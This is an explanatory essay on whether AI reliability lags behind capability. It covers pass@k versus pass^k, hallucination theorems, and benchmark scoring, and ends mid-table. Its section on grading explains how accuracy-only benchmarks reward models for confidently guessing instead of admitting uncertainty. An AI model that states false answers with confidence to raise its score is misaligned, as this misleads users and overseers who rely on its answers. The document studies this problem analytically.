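# Whether AI Reliability Lags Behind AI Capability, and Whether That Would Slow AI Progress

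## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI system's capability is what it can do at its best or on average, and its reliability is how dependably it does it. Both have improved in recent years, but researchers disagree about whether they have improved at the same pace. Some argue that reliability lags, that the gap will close slowly, and that this will slow the automation of work, including AI research. The dispute is mostly about large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

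On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that many mathematicians regarded as the most important open problem in their field. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge found the proof while working with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checking programs had accepted it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

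That same autumn, similar chatbots gave Americans wrong answers about how to vote. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) described a test of seven AI platforms in which 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. A third of Claude's voting answers were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Microsoft Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of NPR's reporting. In a separate Washington Post test, described in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), ChatGPT listed a US Senate race in Missouri that did not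 exist.

These comparisons are not like for like. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays Quanta Magazine's account that the Riemann proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work. Lean also rejects any step that does not follow, whereas a voter gets one answer from a chatbot, with no check to catch a mistake. Expert guidance can't fully explain the difference, though, because according to the same account, OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

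### Terms

Researchers usually report capability as accuracy, the share of a benchmark's tasks that a system gets right. Reliability has several parts. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four of them from aviation, nuclear power and car safety. Consistency means behaving the same way when a task is repeated. Robustness means coping with slight changes in conditions, such as when a user rewords an instruction or a tool times out. Predictability means that the system's stated confidence is a usable guide to whether it has succeeded. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, means that failures do limited damage.

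Consistency is the easiest of these for an ordinary user to notice. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which covers 22 of those questions, found accurate answers to many of them, but also outdated facts and a handful of clear inconsistencies.

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it completes 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. Researchers measure this by grouping tasks by confidence and comparing the average confidence in each group with the success rate. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to tasks the system completes than to tasks it fails. Researchers usually measure it as the share of success-failure pairs in which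 the success received the higher confidence, so guessing scores 50%. A system that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its stated confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact, such as the one about the Missouri Senate race. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that are false. It means little without the total used to calculate it, because models can also abstain (decline to answer or say "I don't know"). Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 45 correctly and 15 falsely, and abstains on 40. Its false answers are 15% of all questions, 25% of the questions it attempted, and 27% of the questions it did not answer correctly. Published benchmarks differ in which total they use.

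An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to work through a problem in text before answering, using reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that succeed). A verifier is anything that checks an output, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems.

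Engineers count reliability in nines. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, so 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three.

### Three premises and a conclusion

Put in its simplest form, the argument runs:

1. Reliability has improved more slowly than capability.
2. Each further nine costs at least as much as the last.
3. Automating AI research needs many nines.

Therefore AI research will not accelerate as fast as the peak performance of AI systems suggests.

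The conclusion is that AI progress would be slower than predicted by forecasts that treat the best thing a model has done as a guide to what a thousand unsupervised copies of it will do. Progress could still accelerate a good deal. The conclusion depends on all three premises, and any one of them could be false even if the other two are true.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are the leading advocates of the view that reliability lags behind capability. Their group's study found only small reliability gains across 24 months of model releases. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the field, has argued for years that hallucination follows from the way language models work and that making them larger will not fix it. The evidence on whether reliability lags includes mathematical proofs about hallucination, factual benchmarks, training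 experiments, repeated runs of agents, records of errors in deployed products, and estimates of agents' time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. If the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, that is evidence against a widening gap between capability and reliability.

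How much work each nine of reliability takes is a question for engineering history and for experiments that build reliable systems from unreliable parts. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, calls the process a "march of nines" in which every nine takes the same amount of work. In *New Paper*, a post about the Princeton study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan likewise expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

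If every nine takes the same effort, steady effort cuts the failure rate exponentially, and a field that added one nine a year would go from 90% to 99.999% in four years. The argument therefore holds only if each nine takes a lot of effort, or if later nines take more effort than earlier ones. The premise of equal effort per nine would be false if a single change, such as a much better verifier, delivered several nines at once.

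These advocates' writings give the least direct support to the claim that AI research needs many nines. In their post, Rabanser and colleagues say that autonomous operation in high-stakes settings requires three to five nines, but AI research is a different sort of activity. Researchers can repeat a failed training run and lose only computing time, whereas a false result that nobody catches can mislead everyone who builds on it. How much error research tolerates therefore depends on how often researchers catch errors and what resources that takes. Economic models of automation and direct studies of AI systems doing research can provide evidence on this.

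Refuting one premise would not show that an intelligence explosion is coming, because a shortage of computing power or good ideas could slow research even if AI systems never made a mistake.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures capture the difference between what an agent can do and what it does dependably. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

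pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass@10 of almost 100%, because the chance that it fails all ten attempts is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. Its pass^10, the chance that it succeeds on all ten, is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. A developer could truthfully say that, in ten tries, this agent is nearly certain to solve any task or that it is likely to fail at least once.

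The benchmark *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents in simulated retail and airline customer service, introduced pass^k and explains when to use it instead of pass@k. Pass@k suits work with a good verifier, such as code that must pass unit tests, because the user can discard the failures and keep the success. Pass^k suits work such as customer service, where the agent gets one attempt per customer and each failure affects a customer. Pass@k therefore fits a search for a proof that Lean can check, while pass^k fits advice about voter registration deadlines. This difference explains much of the contrast between the proof and the voting answers.

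Accuracy alone can't distinguish capability from reliability. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has the same 90% accuracy as the agent above. But its pass@10 and pass^10, averaged over all tasks, are also both 90%, and its owner can learn which tasks to keep away from it. Yet researchers mostly publish single-run accuracy. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the many papers that report only pass@1, the average success rate on one attempt, and too often estimate it from a single run. The historical record of reliability is therefore much thinner than that of capability, which weakens claims about their relative pace.

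High reliability also takes many trials to measure. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, runs each of its 507 tasks 20 times, which is more than is usual in the field. But an agent that succeeds in all 20 trials of a task could still have a true success rate as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing a success rate of at least 99.9% on one task takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

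*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) observes that the gap between pass@1 and pass@k marks solutions that a model can already produce, but not consistently. Further training might make those solutions routine. However, the paper warns that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model will achieve after training, so this has to be tested experimentally.

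### Long chains of steps

The arithmetic of pass^k also applies within a task. If a job has n steps and every one must go right, the chance of finishing is the per-step success rate raised to the power n. At 99% per step, an agent completes 70 steps about half the time (0.99 to the 70th power is 0.495). To do as well on 700 steps, it needs 99.9% per step. Each tenfold increase in length requires another nine, which is the main reason to think a long, unsupervised research project would need many nines.

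| Success rate per attempt or step | At least one success in 10 | 10 successes in a row | 70 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | nearly 100% | 35% | 0.06% |
| 99% | nearly 100% | 90% | 49% |
| 99.9% | nearly 100% | 99% | 93% |
| 99.99% | nearly 100% | 99.9% | 99.3% |

The calculation makes two assumptions. The first is that steps are independent and equally risky. This amounts to a constant hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next moment of a task given no failure so far. Real failures may cluster, however. If the 1% of steps that fail were all in a few impossible tasks, the agent would complete every other task, however long, and the formula would greatly underestimate its success rate on long tasks.

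The other assumption is that errors go unrepaired, and much of the disagreement depends on it. Suppose the agent, or a verifier checking its work, fixes nine in ten errors before they do harm. The effective failure rate drops from 1% per step to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 70 steps rises from 49% to 93%. Repair therefore adds a nine of reliability without any improvement in the underlying model.

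Some people think AI does not need more nines of reliability if its work can be checked and retried. A reader makes this case in a comment on the essay *AI's Reliability Gap*, which argues that systems too erratic for office work will not string together the thousands or millions of precise steps needed to take over the world. The reader replies that more AI can compensate for unreliable AI. Human programmers constantly make mistakes, which the software industry manages through testing, review and bug reports, and the reader argues that separate models with little shared context could do those jobs too. However, the reader suspects that running so many models still costs too much. There is some evidence that AI can check other people's work. Torres notes that when a 940-page human-written draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis appeared on the same day as Alpöge's, readers using AI models reported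 problems in it within hours.

Checking helps only as far as the verifier can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Lean can do this for proofs. For the voter guides, Schaul and Duncan found that the chatbots' errors often came from inaccurate websites. A second chatbot consulting the same sites would have approved those errors.

Others accept that nines matter but think the trends show reliability keeping up, or arriving soon enough for the lag not to matter. Rabanser and colleagues raise this objection to their own argument. Reliability could be improving quickly even if it is improving more slowly than capability, and if the current trend in their reliability scores continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% in three years. They reject the straight line because they expect every tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the previous one. The disagreement is partly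 over which scale to use, since a move from 99% to 99.9% is barely visible on a chart of percentage points but as large as the move from 90% to 99% on a chart of nines.

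## Proofs about whether language models must hallucinate

Several theorems show that a language model must hallucinate, but each holds only under certain assumptions. Most of the dispute is about whether the model is allowed to say "I don't know". People often cite the theorems as proof that nobody can fix hallucination. If that were true, factual reliability would have a fixed ceiling while capability kept rising.

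Most of the theorems concern only pretraining, the first stage of training. In this stage, a developer fits a model to a huge body of text so that it can predict what comes next. This produces a base model. In post-training, the developer adjusts the base model so that it answers questions helpfully and truthfully. Chatbots such as ChatGPT have gone through both stages.

### Facts that appear only once

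*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that a base model which predicts text well will invent facts even if its training text contains no errors. The proof uses a greatly simplified setting in which each document contains at most one factual claim, every claim is true, and the training documents are independent samples from the source the model is trained to imitate.

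The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Kalai and Vempala's example is that a certain woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Nobody can work out from other sentences whether this is true. But the fact that 572 is less than 120,523 follows from the rules of arithmetic, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a model to get it wrong.

Calibration here refers to how often a model generates a claim, not the confidence it states. Roughly, a base model is calibrated if the claims it generates with a given probability appear about that often in real text. Pretraining pushes models toward calibration because a model that gives some kinds of claim too much or too little probability predicts text worse than it could.

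The Good-Turing estimate can be used to work out how much of its output a calibrated model should give to facts it has never seen. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It uses the share of statements that appear exactly once in a corpus to estimate the share of future statements that the corpus does not contain. If a corpus contains a million statements of fact and 200,000 of them appear only once, a statement picked at random has a one in five chance of having no other copy. The next statement from the same source is in much the same position, so it has about a one in five chance of being new.

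A calibrated model trained on this corpus gives about 20% of its output to statements it has not seen. It can't tell which of those are true, and there are vastly more false lunches than true ones, so nearly all of that 20% is false. Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets of n documents:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

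The hallucination rate here is a share of everything the model generates. The 300 multiplies a ratio that is usually tiny, because false combinations of person, food and place far outnumber true ones. With a million documents, the last term is 0.7 percentage points. The bound also assumes that no unseen claim is much more likely to be true than the others.

If half of all posts about lunch appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. Few references to books and articles appear only once, because authors, publishers and libraries all list them, so the lower bound on how often a model invents them is close to zero. Yet early chatbots were notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes, such as limited model capacity, and warn against taking their theorem to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

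Collecting more text may not help, because in many collections with a few common items and many rare ones, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. This gives some support to Marcus's view that making models larger will not eliminate hallucination, at least for obscure facts and base models.

*Innovation* (2026) proves that no amount of training data can drive hallucination to zero while a model still produces claims absent from that data. The model must hallucinate at a rate comparable to its innovation rate, which is the probability that it produces such claims. It can still hallucinate less by producing them less often. Kalai and Vempala's bound doesn't rule out zero hallucination for a large corpus unless one keeps their assumption about how probable the individual facts are. Without that assumption, the bound has an error term that grows with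 the corpus and eventually makes it useless.

### Generating text and recognizing valid text

Kalai and Vempala's model did not include questions or the option of declining to answer them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) added both. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

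Their main theorem says that generating valid text is at least as hard as recognizing it. Imagine a test made up half of valid statements from real text and half of plausible errors picked at random, where the task is to label each one valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of errors, with |V| and |E| for their sizes, and accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

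err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of the "is it valid" test that it gets wrong. The correction |V|/|E| is small when there are many ways to be wrong for each way to be right. The other correction, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how much probability the model puts above the cut-off and how much real text puts there.

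The proof treats the two sides of the cut-off separately. Above it are the false statements that the classifier wrongly accepts. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Below the cut-off are the valid statements that the classifier wrongly rejects. A calibrated model gives the statements below the cut-off about the same total probability as they have in real text. Valid statements can account for very little of the model's total, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to false statements.

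δ should be small because, if it weren't, scaling the probability of everything above the cut-off up or down would improve the model's predictions. Pretraining searches for improvements of this sort, so it should find that one.

Birthdays show what the inequality means in practice. Where the training text never mentions someone's birthday, no classifier can do better than a coin flip on claims about it. That makes err_iiv about one half and err nearly 100%, as one would expect from a guess among 365 dates. For a mixture of famous and obscure people, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound based on the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once. With N training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, at least 99% of the time,

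err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the base model should give a false date for about 20% of birthday questions, provided that those questions resemble its training data. The correction terms matter more than the usual summary of this result suggests, because with a million examples and perfect calibration they reduce the guaranteed minimum rate of false dates to 7.7%. That minimum rises to 18.0% with 100 million examples and 18.9% with a billion.

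The bound is also nearly the best possible. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) describes a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate. The model memorizes every birthday in the training data. When asked about anyone else, it answers "I don't know" as often as the real text does for that question, and otherwise picks a date at random.

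This model also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. A good imitator abstains only as often as the writers it imitates, and they wrote about what they knew. For example, people who write obituaries know the date of birth, so a language model that learns to write obituaries will include a date even when it doesn't know the right one.

Kalai and colleagues say that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns (2025) largely corroborate the predicted relationship between hallucination, calibration and the singleton rate. They also apply the theorem to errors unrelated to rare facts, such as miscounting letters. DeepSeek-V3 gave 2 or 3 as the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten trials. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gets around this by spelling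 the word out, and it reliably finds the one D. A better model can therefore remove some of the errors that the inequality covers, but reasoning can't recover a fact that nobody recorded, such as a stranger's birthday.

These limits do not apply to a model that abstains whenever it lacks the fact. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a calculator with a fixed list of questions and answers and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. Its err is zero, so by the inequality its δ must be large. It predicts text terribly, because people do not write "I don't know" nearly that often. Post-training can move a model in this direction. OpenAI tested GPT-4 and found that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that reinforcement learning made it less so.

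### The diagonal argument

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reach a broader conclusion with a different argument. They define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's answer and the one correct answer, and assume only that the model is a computer program that always produces an output.

We can imagine a table with a row for every language model at every stage of its training and a column for every possible question. Each cell holds one model's answer to one question. We can then define a "truth" that disagrees with the table along its diagonal, so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is now wrong about at least one question. To make every model wrong infinitely often, we can choose a correct answer to question n that differs from the answers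 of all the first n models. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every question after it. The mathematician Georg Cantor used the same trick in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

The obvious objection is that the proof applies to every computer program, since it doesn't depend on neural networks, training data or text prediction. A search engine or a pocket calculator would fail in the same way, given a "truth" built to contradict it. That invented truth is computable, so some other program gets all of it right. Xu and colleagues rule out a single learner that could match every computable truth, but answering questions about birthdays or voting deadlines doesn't require one.

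Xu and colleagues also give less contrived examples. Some problems, such as listing every string of length n for large n, take more computing time than any existing language model spends on an answer, and a model that answers them anyway will get them wrong. Every algorithm faces these limits, and a model can decline the question.

Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may refuse any number of questions before it answers one. The theorem also applies only to models that learn from examples of questions and answers. Xu and colleagues therefore exclude models with tools such as search engines and databases, which supply information by another route.

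They also acknowledge that their theorem offers little insight into probabilities. This is a serious gap when judging reliability, because infinitely many errors can still be very rare. Suppose half of all questions are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three, and so on. There are infinitely many possible questions of more than 20 words, but only about one question in a million is that long. A model that failed on all of them but answered every shorter question correctly would have six nines of reliability.

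Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turned this observation into a theorem. They first strengthened the negative result by constructing a single "truth" on which every possible language model makes infinitely many errors. They then proved that, even for such a truth, a training method exists that makes the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small. The method needs enough training examples, all of them correct and drawn from the same distribution as users' questions.

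Suzuki and colleagues' method is pure memorization. The model stores every question and answer it has seen and returns a blank for anything else. Given enough examples, it will almost certainly have seen every question of ordinary length. But the number of examples needed can be huge, because the method assumes no patterns in language. Even if nearly all questions had at most 20 characters from an alphabet of 27, their formula would require more than 10^34 examples to guarantee a hallucination rate below 1%. They acknowledge this and do not recommend the method. They wanted to show that when models hallucinate in practice, the cause lies in the data or the algorithm, and the diagonal argument can't explain it.

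They succeed in that, but the result is little reassurance about actual error rates. It is also more compatible with Kalai and Vempala's singleton bound than they suggest. They set that bound aside as a theorem about training data that differ from the real world, but it assumes the training data come from the same distribution the model is imitating. The two theorems differ only in how much training data they focus on. When the data cover nearly every question, few answers are missing, and both theorems allow a hallucination rate near zero.

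Xu and colleagues conclude from their theorem that language models without outside aids, such as databases or human control, cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically. That may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which applies equally to a model that errs once in a trillion answers and one that errs on every other answer.

### Why grading rewards guessing

In the second half of their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that post-trained models still make things up, even though they can abstain, because of how developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is right with probability p has an expected score of p if it answers and zero if it abstains, so guessing is better whenever there is any chance of being right.

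In the birthday example, a model might know 80% of the dates and have no idea about the other 20%. If it abstains on those, it scores 80% and states no falsehoods. If it guesses, it gets about one in 365 of them right, which raises its score to about 80.05% but makes almost 20% of its answers false. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy will rank the guessing model above the abstaining one.

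Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth, WildBench, gave a little. They also report a real case of the ranking problem on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained far more often and made many fewer errors.

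Their remedy is an old one from school exams: take points off for wrong answers, and tell the test-taker how many. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L. The expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p)L

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for the penalty, which gives L = t/(1 − t). For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3, and the *Nature* version has 3.)

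| Confidence threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 80% sure | Expected score if 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −19.00 | −4.00 |

At a threshold of 0.9, a model that is 80% sure should abstain and one that is 95% sure should answer. Each additional nine in the threshold multiplies the penalty for an error by about ten. A benchmark meant to reward 99.9% reliability would have to deduct 999 points for each error, cancelling the credit from 999 correct answers.

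For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested how the grading rule affects whether a simple fix looks worthwhile, using four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the fix.

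They then wrote the scoring rule into each question. With a stated penalty equivalent to 1 point, the fix raised every model's average score, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. It helped even under a rule that models should always guess, because the models then used their two attempts to pick the better answer. The models were also badly overconfident. At penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points, all four scored worse without the fix than a program that replied "I don't know" to every question, which would score zero.

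The incentive argument proves what an optimal test-taker would do, but not how much of the hallucination in today's chatbots comes from grading. Training runs that reward abstention can test that directly. In practice, as Kalai and colleagues admit, users hardly ever state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model that handles stated penalties well still has to judge how much an error would matter to the person asking.

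### What abstaining costs

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. This is compatible with the theorem that calibrated models must hallucinate. A calibrated base model must make errors if it answers about as often as the text it learned from, but a post-trained model can answer less often. When a model abstains, though, the user still has to find the answer some other way, so a model that abstains too often can't automate much work.

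How much a model has to give up depends on its discrimination. With perfect discrimination, the model that knows 80% of birthdays would abstain on the other 20% and lose only a few lucky guesses. If it had no discrimination, it would assign 80% confidence to every answer, so a threshold of 0.9 would make it abstain on every question. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers detected hallucinations from a model's internal activity, its probabilities or its answers to follow-up questions, so real models evidently have some discrimination. None of the theorems quantifies how much they could have.

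Other proofs concern the range of a model's output. As Kalai and colleagues summarize them, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) showed that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A cautious model can keep to a narrow set of statements that are very likely to be valid, but then it leaves out much that is true and useful. This is a problem for a system meant to do research, which has to say new things, unless something else can check its output. The Riemann proof avoided this problem because Lean could reject anything invalid.

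*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) offers no new theorem, but it helpfully restates the trade-off in terms of computability. Logicians know of pairs of sets of questions, one where the answer is yes and one where it is no, that no program can sort without error. A program that may say "I don't know" can avoid being wrong about them, but it must then abstain on infinitely many questions that do have answers. If it abstained on only finitely many, someone could add those answers by hand and get a program that sorts every question correctly, which is impossible. Like the diagonal argument, this doesn't show how often a user would meet one of those questions.

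Memory may be a more practical limit. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a model that has to tell facts from non-facts with limited storage, when facts are rare among plausible claims. They prove that, even with perfect data and optimal training, the most efficient use of memory is to give high confidence to some false claims rather than to forget some facts and abstain on them. Their experiments on synthetic and real data were consistent with this result. It helps explain why models invent references to publications, which the singleton bound does not explain.

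The theorem builds on the theory of Bloom filters, which compactly record which items belong to a set but wrongly accept some that don't. In the classical result, a filter that never rejects a genuine item needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per item to keep the share of outsiders it accepts down to ε. Each tenfold cut in ε therefore takes about 3.3 more bits per item. In this idealized setting, each added nine of reliability takes the same amount of extra memory, which matches the constant effort per nine that Karpathy and the Princeton group expect in general. But a language model's parameters are a much messier kind of memory, and ε is the share of false claims the model would accept, not the share of its answers that are false.

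Developers can avoid the memory limit by letting a model look facts up. Kalai and Vempala note that their analysis supports using lookup even if the database contains nothing beyond the training data. But searches sometimes find nothing useful, and when that happens, a model graded only on accuracy still scores higher by guessing.

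## Factual accuracy benchmarks across model generations

In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, that made up facts about people more often than their predecessor, o1. OpenAI (2025) disclosed this in the models' system card, a safety report it publishes with major releases. On PersonQA, OpenAI's own set of questions about people, o1 hallucinated 16% of the time, o3 33% and o4-mini 48%. But o3 also answered 59% of the questions correctly, up from 47% for o1. This rise in both capability and hallucination started much of the current debate about whether reliability lags.

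OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes both more accurate claims and more false ones. The company had expected o4-mini to do badly, because smaller models know less about the world. It added that the cause needed more research.

Testing that explanation requires knowing whether the hallucination rate is a share of all questions or only of those the model answered, and OpenAI did not specify this. It is probably a share of all questions. In the same system card, o4-mini got 20% right on the public SimpleQA benchmark and had a hallucination rate of 79%, which leaves 1%, and OpenAI later reported that o4-mini abstains on 1% of SimpleQA questions. If the same holds for PersonQA, o1 abstained on 37% of its questions and o3 on 8%. The last two rows of this table depend on that assumption.

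| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions attempted | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 30% | 80% | 75% |

On these figures, o3 attempted 29 more questions per hundred than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. That fits OpenAI's explanation but is not very reassuring, because the extra answers improve the score only if a wrong answer loses less than about 70% of the points a right one earns. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, o1 scores 31 and o3 scores 26.

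The results also depend a good deal on which total is used. o3 did worse than o1 on all three, but the ratio between them ranges from 1.4 to 2.7. o3 did better than o4-mini on the first two and worse on the third.

PersonQA supports only limited conclusions. OpenAI has not published the questions, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test or check the grading. The increase in hallucination from o1 to o3 was also much smaller on SimpleQA, from 44% to 51%, with almost equal accuracy. GPT-4.5, a February 2025 model without reasoning training, did better than o3 on PersonQA, with 78% accuracy and a 19% hallucination rate, according to figures Anand compiled from OpenAI's model cards. The rise from 16% to 33% on PersonQA therefore describes only one company's reasoning models, and training experiments are needed to tell whether reinforcement learning caused it.

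### OpenAI's later system cards

Four months later, OpenAI had reversed the trend on SimpleQA, at least for its small reasoning models. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions and answered 26% incorrectly, compared with 75% answered incorrectly by o4-mini. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 22% instead of 24%. Kalai and colleagues take this comparison from the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, where the o4-mini figures differ slightly from the April ones.

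Nearly all of this came from GPT-5-thinking-mini answering less often. When it did answer, it was still wrong 54% of the time, compared with 76% for o4-mini.

By the time of GPT-5.2, in December 2025, OpenAI was also measuring errors on prompts meant to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where the rates were far lower. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, a secondary report on the system card, gives the share of claims that were incorrect as 1.1% for GPT-5, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2, all in their reasoning versions. The share of responses with at least one major error was 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%. GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5 on both measures, and the 40% improvement in the headline is relative to GPT-5.1. Compared with GPT-5, GPT-5.2 cut the two error rates by 27% and 21%.

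OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. This comparison may overstate the improvement, because OpenAI may have selected some of the conversations for errors that GPT-5.5 itself had made. OpenAI also reran a sample of past ChatGPT conversations with the new model and found that it concealed uncertainty roughly 10% less often.

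The seven main findings at the start of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover topics such as cyberattacks, jailbreaks and monitoring, and none is about factual errors. The system cards from o3 to GPT-6 Astra use different tests and totals, so their figures don't form a single trend. An outside benchmark is more useful for tracking changes across these models.

### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

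*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduced a test that penalizes wrong answers. The test has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. The model gets no search engine or other tools. The prompt instructs it to answer only if it is confident, and states that abstaining is better than being wrong.

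A second model grades each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right, "28.0" is wrong, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. Two measures then combine the grades:

score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

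The score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that abstains on every question gets 0. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions the model got right. It is meant to measure what the model does when it doesn't know the answer, but people easily misread it as the share of answers that are false. The following example, with 100 questions and no partly right answers, shows how misleading that reading can be.

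| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
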